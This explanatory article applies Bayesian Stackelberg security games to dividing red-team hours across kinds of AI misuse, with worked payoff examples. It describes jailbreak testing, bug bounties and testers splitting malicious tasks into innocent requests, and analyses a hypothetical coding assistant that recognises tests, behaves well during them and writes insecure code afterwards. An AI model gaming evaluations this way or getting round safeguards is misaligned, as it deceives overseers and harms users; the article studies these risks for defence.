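# Bayesian Stackelberg security games for allocating AI red-team effort

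## Red teaming and the advantage of committing first

A Bayesian Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who cannot guard everything and an attacker who watches before striking. The defender goes first and commits to a probability of guarding each place, without knowing which of several kinds of attacker it will face. Security agencies in the United States have used such models to schedule airport police, air marshals and coast guard patrols. In 2026 researchers proposed using them to allocate the limited hours that experts spend trying to make an AI model misbehave before its developer releases it.

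The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as any systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI, testers often search for inputs that trigger behaviour the developer does not want. One such input is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards so that it produces something harmful. The safeguards may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a second model that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how the institute's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the developer's own policies forbid.

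The evaluator is whoever decides where the red-team effort goes, which may be the developer, a contractor or a government institute. If the red team finds a flaw early enough, the developer can try to repair it before an attacker finds it too, but flaws in areas that nobody examined remain unrepaired.

### More misuse than anyone can test

Cybersecurity alone includes many kinds of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of the cyber uses it wants the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model to block. The list has eighteen headings, and the one on developing malware names fourteen kinds of malicious tool. The list does not cover fraud without a cyber element, or anything in biology or chemistry.

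Attackers can also phrase a request for each kind of misuse in any number of ways. Participants in one 2025 competition found over 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercially deployed AI systems, an average of more than 3,000 per system, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can test a language model exhaustively and that red teaming covers only part of the risk.

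The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies widely. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Both tests concerned biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first system, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI's testers had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. They also found that a model that was hard to break on biology could be much easier to break on other subjects, so an evaluator can infer little from a model's resistance to one kind of request about its resistance to another.

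Some later searches have taken far more work. A public bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, which paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. SC Media reported in June 2026 that it produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. That is about 500 hours per jailbreak found. The result could mean that the model is sturdy, or that 1,000 hours is little when spread over so many kinds of misuse, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which. The worst behaviour that testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed a level of sycophancy in one of its models that led it to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

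People also disagree about what counts as a finding. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that, in the same month, a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. So a jailbreak can be very useful to an attacker or almost useless. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. An evaluator with a fixed number of hours has to weigh different kinds of misuse by how much damage each could do and who is likely to try it.

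### What the leader gains by going first

An evaluator can gain an advantage by committing in advance to how it will spend its hours, even if attackers can find out the plan. A game with four outcomes shows why. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents the game, which is adapted from work by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm.

One player, the leader, picks a row, and the other, the follower, picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's, where a payoff is a number that measures how much a player values that outcome.

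| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Row a is better for the leader whatever the follower does, because it gives the leader 2 rather than 1 in column c, and 4 rather than 3 in column d. The follower can work this out, so it expects a and picks c, which gives it 1 rather than 0. This makes c the follower's best response to a, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other side does. The leader gets 2. Neither player could do better by changing only its own choice, so the pair (a, c) is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game.

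Now suppose the leader can commit to row b, meaning that it fixes this choice beforehand in a way the follower can observe and believe. The follower's best response is d, which gives it 2 rather than the 0 it would get from c, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by committing to a row that is worse for it in both columns, because the follower's choice now depends on the leader's. The commitment must be binding, because once the follower has settled on d, the leader could get 4 by switching back to a, and a follower who suspected this would go back to c.

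The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution from which a player draws its action. If the leader commits to choosing a or b with equal probability, the follower expects a payoff of 0.5 from c and 1 from d. It therefore plays d, and the leader's average payoff is 3.5.

To find the best odds of all, let *x* be the probability of row a.

- Column c pays the follower 1 in row a and 0 in row b, so its expected payoff there is *x*.
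- Column d pays it 0 in row a and 2 in row b, so its expected payoff there is 2(1 − *x*).
- The follower is therefore willing to play d as long as 2(1 − *x*) ≥ *x*, which means *x* ≤ 2/3.
- While the follower plays d, the leader expects 4*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 + *x*, which grows with *x*.

So the leader should raise *x* to two thirds, which gives it a payoff of 3⅔. If *x* is any higher, the follower switches to c and the leader's payoff drops to 1 + *x*, which is at most 2.

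When the leader plays a with probability exactly two thirds, the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the figure of 3.67 assumes that it picks d, which the leader prefers. This assumption usually matters little, because a leader who plays a with probability 0.66 gives the follower a strict reason to choose d and still gets 3.66. The larger risk is playing a too often, which makes the leader's payoff drop sharply. If the follower values the outcome (b, d) at 1.9 instead of 2, two thirds is slightly too high. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 1.67, less than it would have got without committing.

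The leader's commitment can help or hurt the follower. The follower gets a payoff of 1 when both players move at once and 2 when the leader commits to row b, which benefits both players. When the leader commits to its best mix of rows, the follower gets only 2/3, because the leader plays row b just often enough to keep the follower in column d.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as those it could get by moving simultaneously. Part of the reason is that the leader can always commit to the probabilities it would have used anyway. The guarantee does not extend to a leader who must commit to a single fixed action. For example, if a watchman announces that he will stand at the north gate every night, a burglar can use the south one.

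The leader's best commitment also depends on what the follower sees. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, distinguish followers who learn the leader's long-run odds from followers who see the particular action drawn, and point out that randomising does not help against the second kind. In the small game, a follower who could see the row before choosing would answer a with c and b with d. The two-thirds mix would then bring the leader an average of 2.33, while committing to b outright would bring 3.

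### Too few guards, and several kinds of attacker

In a security game, the leader is a defender with too few resources to protect all its targets, and the follower is an attacker who observes how likely each target is to be covered and then chooses one to attack. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the payoffs usually depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender was covering it. Covering the attacked target never leaves the defender worse off or the attacker better off.

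Suppose one guard protects a vault and a shop. A robber takes 3 from the vault or 1 from the shop if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there. The defender loses whatever the robber takes. If the guard always stands at the vault, the robber goes to the shop and the defender loses 1 every night. If the guard instead chooses at random, with a three in four chance of standing at the vault, the robber can expect 0.75 from the vault (a quarter of 3) and 0.75 from the shop (three quarters of 1). No other odds would lower the robber's best expected take. The vault gets most of the guarding because it holds more, but the shop needs some too, because otherwise the robber would always go there.

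All of this assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender is unsure. The attacker is one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the defender assigns a prior probability to each type. In the formulation of Paruchuri and colleagues, the defender commits to one set of odds for its own actions, and whichever type it faces makes its best response to them. The defender therefore chooses the odds that give it the highest average payoff, weighting each type by its prior probability. The types might be a professional after the vault and a teenager after the shop. With AI, they could differ in skill as well as in aim. AISI's expert took seven hours to develop an attack, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar one.

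Adding a second follower type can change the leader's best strategy. Suppose the game above also has a follower who prefers column *c* whichever row the leader plays. Against this type the leader gets 1 + *x*, so it does best to play *a* every time, for a payoff of 2. Against the original type it still does best with the two-thirds mix. The leader has to commit before it knows which type it faces, so the best choice depends on the prior. If the original type has probability *p*, the two-thirds mix yields 1⅔ + 2*p* on average, while always playing *a* yields 2 against either type. The mix is better when *p* is above one sixth, so a leader who gives the original type a one in ten chance of appearing should always play *a*.

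The idea of committing first comes from economics. In the 1930s Heinrich von Stackelberg took an existing model of two producers who choose their output at the same time, and argued that a firm able to fix its output first would gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld trace the idea's later development through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used commitment to explain the value of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Stengel and Zamir analyzed the payoffs from committing to a mixed strategy in a 2004 report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, the forerunner of their 2010 article. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm examined how hard it is to compute the best commitment. A computer can find it quickly when there is a single follower type, but with several types the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large case. Even so, Los Angeles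 International Airport began trying out ARMOR in 2007, a scheduling system built around an algorithm by Paruchuri and colleagues. One of those colleagues, Milind Tambe, is also among the researchers who proposed in 2026 that AI evaluators treat their reviewers as the guards and the fields in which people use a model, such as coding, medicine and law, as the targets.

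## How red teaming becomes a security game

Kim and colleagues presented that proposal in May 2026 at a conference on multi-agent systems, in a track for "blue sky" ideas. The defender in their game is the organisation that audits a model, and its reviewers may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. Solving the game only determines where to assign the reviewers, who then do ordinary red teaming in their own field.

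Kim and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no experiments or solved example, and they do not work out what changes when there might be several types of jailbreaker. Anyone who wants to use the idea has to fill in the missing parts first.

### Four payoffs for each target

Each target has four payoffs. The evaluator and the attacker each have one payoff for an attack on the target when it is covered and another for when it is not. Here are some invented payoffs for a single target, "help with writing malware".

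| | Flaw already repaired | Flaw still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator** | 0 | −8 |
| **Attacker** | −1 | 5 |

The attacker loses 1 against a repaired flaw because a failed attempt wastes time and perhaps loses the attacker an account. Let *c* be the target's coverage, the probability that somebody has found and repaired its flaw before the attacker tries it. The attacker's expected payoff is then 5(1 − *c*) − *c*, or 5 − 6*c*, and the evaluator's is −8(1 − *c*).

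Because nothing else affects the payoffs in the standard game, the model stays small. An evaluator with eighteen targets, one for each heading on Anthropic's list of cyber misuse, needs four payoffs per target, or 72 in total, rather than a separate payoff for every way of dividing its testers. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption, because an attacker who finds one while attempting fraud can use it for malware too. The value of attacking one target then depends on what the evaluator has repaired elsewhere.

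Kim and colleagues illustrate the payoffs with coding and medicine. A model may make more errors in coding, but they usually do little damage, while its rarer medical errors could do far more. An hour of review therefore prevents more harm in some fields than in others. Their adversary can represent either a person who exploits lightly monitored fields or uncertainty about where the model will fail. Reviewing medicine more closely does not cause a model to make more errors in law, so an evaluator worried about accidents can assign each reviewer where they will reduce expected harm the most. The evaluator has a reason to solve a game only when an attacker responds to coverage.

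Kim and colleagues acknowledge several open problems. Payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as the average error, but there is no settled way to set them. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework describes them all as resources in one game. Many tasks have several steps, so it is unclear what should count as a single target. An evaluator would also have to learn how attackers behave from small collections of jailbreak logs and red-team records, while both models and attackers keep changing.

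How much attackers know also matters. In the part of their paper on checking training data, Kim and colleagues concede that attackers will rarely see a whole audit policy, but argue that they often learn part of it, and that a policy that holds up under partial leaks is likely to hold up in milder conditions. This is right when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, because an ill-informed attacker can then do no more damage than a well-informed one, but it can be wrong otherwise. In the earlier game with rows *a* and *b*, the leader's two-thirds mix earns it 3⅔ against a follower who knows the odds, but only 1⅔ against one who does not and therefore sticks with column *c*. An evaluator whose losses do not mirror the attackers' gains should check how well its plan works if they never learn of it.

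### What several attacker types add

When there are several attacker types, each type has its own pair of payoffs at every target and picks its best target against the same coverage. The evaluator's payoffs can also vary by type, since an expert may do more damage than a novice with the same jailbreak.

Averaging the attacker types into one typical attacker can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers would gain 10 from help with fraud and nothing from malware, while the other half would gain 10 from malware and nothing from fraud. Either kind could also gain 6 from stolen personal data. The average attacker gains 5 from fraud, 5 from malware and 6 from data, and so would go after the data. An evaluator that planned for this average would spend its first hours guarding the data, even though every real attacker would choose fraud or malware while both were open.

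Attacker types also respond differently when coverage rises. If the evaluator tests its fraud safeguards more heavily, the fraudsters may move to personal data while the malware writers stay where they are. The evaluator has to know each type's second choice as well as its first, which a single ranking of targets by danger does not show.

Including several attacker types means the evaluator has more to estimate. With eighteen targets and five types, the number of payoffs rises from 72 to 360, and the evaluator also needs the probabilities of four types (the fifth follows because they add up to one). Some of these numbers will be obvious, such as the value of a biological weapon to somebody who only wants to steal money, but most will not.

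### What would measure each part

A target should be something that an attacker can choose and that an evaluator can assign testers to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Counting each combination of area and language as a target would give 112 targets, with few expert hours for each. The boundaries of a policy area can also move between releases, so an output that counted as a flaw in one model may be permitted in the next. Fable 5.1, for example, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a practice it considers more typical of attackers.

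The same release includes a real case of the many-step problem. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that in ten of them the testers had split the job into requests that its policy allows, without showing the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. It is hard to say which target the testers were attacking, because each request was innocent on its own.

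Probe counts are hard to compare because the probes differ in kind. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some written by hand. Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that may call the model 400 times. To set up the game, an evaluator has to estimate the chance that one more hour or dollar of each kind of testing finds a flaw that is still open in a given target. One way is to leave known flaws in a test copy of the model and count how many each team finds. Another is to have two teams work separately on the same target. If they keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few others that they can find, although both may be missing the same ones.

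Anthropic's draft measures of jailbreak severity offer a starting point for estimating payoffs, though Anthropic has said that there is no agreed way to describe severity. The four measures are how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their current tools, how many different offensive tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The first two relate to what an attacker gains from an open flaw, and the other two to how difficult the attack is. None of them directly measures the harm to victims, which the evaluator's own payoffs require.

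An attacker can still gain something from a covered target. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, when the model's safeguards flag a request on most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker whose request is flagged this way still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides, so the payoff for a covered target should be the value of that help minus the cost of trying.

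Measuring types means finding out what attackers want, how skilled they are and how often each type attacks. A type's share of attacks can be very different from its share of users. A developer's records of past misuse would be the natural source for these estimates, though they include only the people it noticed. A developer may also learn something about a user's type after release. For example, OpenAI makes its GPT-6 Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. The basic Bayesian game doesn't allow this kind of adjustment, because the evaluator commits once to a single strategy for all attacker types.

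Finally, an attacker may choose not to attack. If not attacking is worth 0, the attacker in the table above stays away once coverage reaches five sixths, where the expected payoff of attacking, 5 − 6*c*, falls to zero. If the penalty for a failed attempt were 4 instead of 1, coverage of five ninths would be enough. Banning accounts or slowing down suspicious users raises this penalty, so it can replace some red teaming. If there is no penalty for failure, only 100% coverage deters an attacker.

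An attacker's gain from a jailbreak also depends on the alternatives, such as a rival's model, an open-weight model or a search engine, because the gain is only what the jailbreak adds to the best of these. This gain is probably the hardest number to observe, since nobody records the attacks that people decided against. Evaluators may also value an attacker's switch to an alternative differently. A developer might count a move to a competitor's model as a success, but a government institute would not.

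### Other players who might respond to testing

The follower can also be the developer. If a government institute does the testing, the developer may respond to the plan by making the model safe where it expects a test and neglecting the rest. Makers of other products have done this. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and smartphones that run faster during common benchmarks. A regulator facing such a developer also gains from unpredictable tests, but the payoffs differ because the developer wants approval at low cost. Its response also differs, since it moves its safety work, whereas a jailbreaker picks a target.

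The tested model could be a follower too. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that a company will run on 1,000 tests and then, if it passes them all, use 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is sound or that it tends to write insecure code on purpose. If a bad assistant wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test would cut the odds that the assistant is bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that can recognise tests can behave well in all of them and badly afterwards, in which case the company learns nothing from the tests about its later intentions.

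If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, it has to choose one rate of misbehaviour for both. Assuming it gains nothing from behaving well, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure pieces of code. In intermediate cases, the assistant occasionally sees something that could appear only in real use. It may then do best to behave well until it sees such a sign, and Kovařík and colleagues show that running more tests would make no difference. The analysis requires only that the assistant act as if it were choosing strategically, not that it have desires or understanding.

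The concern has some basis in current models. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 was aware of being evaluated at significant rates, and that this awareness did not always appear in its written reasoning. The remedy is to make tests look like real use, and moving testers from fraud to malware does not do that. Kim and colleagues prefer to leave the model out of the list of players and concentrate on the people around it. This seems the better choice for allocating effort against jailbreakers, provided the evaluator has some other reason to trust that its tests are informative.

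Some other work models jailbreaking as a game played within a conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) has the defender lead in every round by accepting, refusing or redirecting a request. The attacker sees the reply and writes the next message. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other ending is worth 0 to both. There are too many possible conversations to list, so the defender samples possible continuations of the current one and blocks those that lead to trouble.

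*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of moves, so the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers after seeing it. It trains one model for each role, updating them in turn, and proves that the defender's replies at the game's equilibrium are always safe if a safe reply, such as a refusal, is always available.

In both of these games the defender answers every message, so it never has to leave anything unguarded. An evaluator with 1,000 hours to divide has to leave some things unguarded, and it must act before it sees any attack. Han and Zhu also count every jailbreak as equally bad, which would give an evaluator no reason to favour one kind of misuse over another. The two kinds of game could still be combined if an evaluator used an attacker model like the one Wen and colleagues train as one of its automated testers, and used the allocation game to decide where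 to send it.

### How a probe turns into coverage

An hour of testing covers a flaw in a model only if the tester finds it, somebody repairs it, and later updates leave the repair in place, whereas a guard covers a gate just by standing there. Coverage is the product of those three probabilities. If testers find a certain flaw half the time, 80% of those finds lead to a working repair, and 90% of those repairs still hold when an attacker arrives, coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. All three figures must describe the same flaws, because a repair rate from easy flaws is little use for hard ones, and the hard ones may be the ones attackers use.

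*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out how long such a process takes. It assumes a fixed set of *N* possible attacks and testing that proceeds in rounds. In each round, testers have at least a chance *e* of finding any given flaw that is still open. Developers repair every reported flaw before the next round, and no update undoes a repair.

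A given flaw stays open through one round with probability at most 1 − *e*, and through *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *e*)ᵗ. The probability that at least one flaw is still open after *t* rounds is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each flaw, so it is at most *N*(1 − *e*)ᵗ. This bound goes to zero as *t* grows, so the developer eventually repairs everything.

With 100 flaws and a 2% chance (*e*) of finding each one per round, the formula that Majumdar and Chavan derive from this bound requires 381 rounds for 95% confidence that no flaws are left. (The formula uses an approximation. Solving the bound directly gives 377.) Having ten times as many flaws raises the requirement to only 496 rounds, while halving *e* doubles it to 761. The requirement therefore depends most on how hard the most obscure flaw is to find, which an evaluator will seldom know because it has not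 found that flaw yet.

In practice *e* tends to fall as *N* rises, because the same effort is spread more thinly. Majumdar and Chavan give an example in which each round tests one attack, chosen at random from the full list. If 100 flaws are open and each repair closes only one, repairing them all takes about 519 rounds on average. The first flaw takes one round to find, but the last takes an average of 100, because only one test in 100 then finds a flaw that is still open. The last ten flaws account for about 293 of the 519 rounds.

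If the 100 flaws fall into ten families of ten, and each repair closes a whole family, the average drops from 519 rounds to about 29. An evaluator might therefore get more from an hour spent working out why an attack succeeded than from an hour spent looking for another. The families also suggest a way to define targets, in which two attacks belong to the same target if the repair for one also stops the other. Even with these broader repairs, a large family that testers rarely come across can take a long time to close.

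The same arithmetic gives the coverage of a single target. If a target has one flaw, each probe has a 2% chance of finding it, and finding it always leads to a lasting repair, then 35 probes bring coverage to 51% and another 35 raise it only to 76%.

These diminishing returns distinguish red teaming from guard duty. An evaluator with 70 probes and two such targets can spend 35 on each and cover both at 51%. If it instead picks one target by coin toss and spends all 70 there, each target's coverage averages only 38%. A guard cannot stand at two gates at once, so an airport has to randomize if it wants to give both some protection. Red-team hours can usually be split. The case for randomizing is stronger for resources that can't be divided, such as a specialist team that needs weeks to prepare for a single subject.

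Majumdar and Chavan allow for repairs that fail. If repairs succeed half the time and failed ones do no damage, *e* is effectively halved and the wait doubles. Lost repairs are a more serious problem, because the guarantee depends on there being none. Suppose testers have a 2% chance per round of finding and closing each open flaw, and each closed flaw has a 1% chance per round of reopening. In the long run, about two thirds of the flaws are closed at any time, and running more rounds at the same rates does not raise that share.

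Developers can at least check for lost repairs. OpenAI tests its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. Majumdar and Chavan suggest a stricter check for filters that screen prompts. Each new version must block every prompt in one growing collection and allow every harmless request in another. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Such a check covers only saved prompts, and a lost repair may first show up in a rephrasing that nobody saved. If a model's answers vary at random, a single successful retest is also not enough to show that a repair still works.

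How an evaluator combines its tools also affects *e*. Suppose automated testing has a 4% chance per round of finding one flaw and no chance of finding a second, while human testers have a 1% chance of finding either. Automated testing alone will never find the second flaw. If each method gets half the rounds, the average chances per round are 2.5% and 0.5%, and the evaluator will eventually find both. Majumdar and Chavan point out that having a tool is not enough, because an organisation may use it so rarely that its total contribution stays small for ever.

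### Attack surfaces that keep growing

All of this assumes a fixed list of attacks. Real lists grow because longer conversations and new tools allow new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for growing lists. Each particular attack is eventually covered for good if testers always have some minimum chance of finding it once it becomes possible, and if repairs work and last.

The system can still be open to some attack at every moment. If the developer works through an endless numbered list of attacks, repairing number 1 in the first round, number 2 in the second, and so on, every attack eventually stops working, but in round 500, attack number 501 still works. An attacker needs only one flaw that is still open, so a promise to repair each flaw eventually offers little reassurance on the day of release.

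A developer can restore the stronger guarantee by capping the length of conversations. There are then only finitely many possible texts, and under the same assumptions the developer eventually finishes repairing them. The number of texts is astronomically large, though, so the guarantee is of little practical use to an evaluator with a few thousand hours. Some target will always have coverage below 100%, and the evaluator still has to decide which.

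### How much defence deters an attacker

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much a defender should spend in total. In their Stackelberg game, a defender and an attacker race to find one potential flaw. The defender finds and removes flaws at rate *m*. If the attacker finds the flaw first, the defender repairs the damage at rate *μ*, so a break-in lasts 1/*μ* on average. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. Each unit of effort costs the attacker *k* and raises its discovery rate by *r*, and a working exploit earns it *v* per unit of time the exploit lasts.

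If the attacker spends effort *a*, it wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). Its expected payoff is that probability times *v*/*μ*, minus *ka*. The first small bit of effort is the most productive, and it earns *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit. If that is no more than *k*, searching does not pay at all. The attacker therefore stays away when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*k*.

To deter the attacker, the defender's discovery rate times its repair rate must reach a threshold. The threshold rises with the attacker's gain and skill at searching, and falls as searching takes more resources. In the paper's illustrative settings, the threshold is 4 and both rates start at 1. At those starting rates, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter it.

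Because the rates multiply, quick repair after release can substitute for testing before it. In one of the paper's numerical cases, where attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all new money into faster repair rather than earlier discovery of flaws. The expected duration of compromise is then 0.30 time units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can invest only in discovery. This result assumes that losses build up steadily while an exploit works. That may be reasonable for a fraud operation that needs the model every day, but it fits badly where a single answer is enough to do the harm, as it might be for someone seeking instructions for a weapon.

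Deterrence may also take more effort than the prevented harm justifies, in which case the best plan lets some attacks happen. The number of attacks is a poor measure of progress. With the repair rate held at 1, raising the discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker in this example search harder, even though its chance of success falls from 75% to 50%. An evaluator that counted attempts would wrongly conclude that security was getting worse.

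The threshold holds for one known attacker. Suppose a novice has a threshold of 1 and an expert, who searches far more efficiently, has a threshold of 16. If the defender raises both rates to 2, the novice is deterred but the expert still succeeds half the time. Whether to raise the rates further depends on how often experts appear and how much damage they do, so the defender again needs a prior over attacker types. The model also has no separate targets, so it can help set the red-team budget but not divide it among targets. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit their numbers to real attacks.

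### How laboratories divide the effort now

Developers currently split the work mainly by type of tester. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic based most of its cyber red teaming on realistic offensive tasks it had written, from exploiting vulnerabilities to building ransomware. It chose tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed one, the cause would probably be its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Outside contractors, automated attackers and Anthropic's own staff then tried to get the model to complete the tasks. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on red teaming before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

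The developer did not control all of the red-team effort. AISI chose for itself what to try on Fable 5. Within hours its testers had a jailbreak for single questions about offensive cyber work, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. According to Anthropic, the roughly 100,000 attempts in the public bug bounty targeted similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, while a private competition tested Fable 5 itself. Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable.

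Three months later, for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave two contractors the same tasks as in earlier releases. This allows comparison between models, but anyone who has followed the earlier reports could guess where much of the effort goes. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, added tasks it had devised independently. Its automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions, and succeeded on two of the borderline ones. The published figures give hours, requests or questions for each tester, but not how much effort went into each kind of misuse.

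OpenAI describes a similar mix of internal testing, external testing and repair for GPT-6 Astra. The new model refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated old attacks, which checks whether repairs have lasted, and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers, which can find flaws that are still open. These two kinds of testing compete for the same budget.

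Bug bounties use payments to direct red-team effort. Anthropic runs a standing programme that pays for universal jailbreaks, with occasional extra programmes for safeguards it has not yet launched. Outside researchers choose what to work on, and the reward encourages them to look for flaws that open many targets at once. But an attacker who wants help with only one kind of fraud does not need a universal jailbreak, and the narrower flaw that would be enough is worth less to those researchers.

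## Computing the best random allocation when the attacker types are known

An evaluator who knows the attacker types, their payoffs and their probabilities can calculate the best random allocation of its red-team effort. It can do this by hand for two targets and two types, but larger cases need a computer. The calculation gets harder mainly as the number of types grows.

### An example with fraud and malware

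Suppose an evaluator has one probe left before release and two targets, help with fraud and help with malware. It commits to probing fraud with probability *x* and malware with probability 1 − *x*. For simplicity, assume that a probe always finds the flaw and that the repair always lasts, so the probed target is closed and the other stays open. Assume also that attackers know *x* but not which target the evaluator probed, though this becomes doubtful once they can try the released model.

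One attacker type is an opportunist who mostly wants money, and the other is a specialist who mostly writes malware. A closed target gives every player a payoff of 0. The invented payoffs for an open target are as follows.

| | Fraud open | Malware open |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain to an opportunist** | 4 | 2 |
| **Gain to a specialist** | 1 | 3 |
| **Loss to the evaluator** | 2 | 10 |

Fraud is open with probability 1 − *x*, so the opportunist expects 4(1 − *x*) from attacking it. Malware is open only if the probe went to fraud, so the opportunist expects 2*x* from malware. It attacks fraud as long as 4(1 − *x*) ≥ 2*x*, or *x* ≤ 2/3. The specialist expects 1 − *x* from fraud and 3*x* from malware, so it attacks fraud only when *x* ≤ 1/4.

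These two switching points divide the evaluator's options into three ranges. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker is an opportunist.

| Chance of probing fraud | Opportunist attacks | Specialist attacks | Evaluator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | fraud | fraud | 2(1 − *x*) |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | fraud | malware | 2*p*(1 − *x*) + 10(1 − *p*)*x* |
| 2/3 to 1 | malware | malware | 10*x* |

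Here is the expected loss for two values of *p*.

| *x* | Loss if *p* = 0.7 | Loss if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| just above 1/4 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| 1/2 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 2/3 | 2.47 | 0.97 |
| just above 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The loss jumps at each switching point because one of the types moves from fraud to malware, where it does more damage. Between the jumps the loss is a straight line, so the best *x* is always at the end of a range. The only two candidates that matter are *x* = 1/4 and *x* = 2/3. At *x* = 1/4 both types attack fraud, so the loss is 1.5 whatever the mix of attackers. At *x* = 2/3 the loss is 2*p*/3 + 20(1 − *p*)/3, or 20/3 − 6*p*, which is below 1.5 when *p* is above 31/36. So the evaluator should probe fraud two thirds of the time if it is more than about 86% sure that the attacker is an opportunist, and a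 quarter of the time otherwise.

Without randomising, the evaluator does best by always probing malware, which leaves fraud open and gives a loss of 2. A poorly chosen random allocation can do worse. When *p* is 0.7, an even split gives an expected loss of 2.2, because it draws the specialist to malware and then leaves malware open half the time. When *p* is 0.95, the even split's expected loss is 1.2, which is better than the fixed choice but worse than the 0.97 available at *x* = 2/3.

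In the 1/4 solution, the evaluator probes malware with probability three quarters, and nobody attacks malware because the probing keeps the specialist away. The probing can therefore look wasteful afterwards, and an evaluator that judged its testing by the number of attacks it stopped would be tempted to cut it.

The evaluator also cannot rely on small adjustments to find the best odds. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the evaluator starts at *x* = 1/4. Moving to 0.3 raises the loss from 1.5 to 1.56, so an evaluator making small adjustments would turn back, even though the loss at 2/3 is only 1.27.

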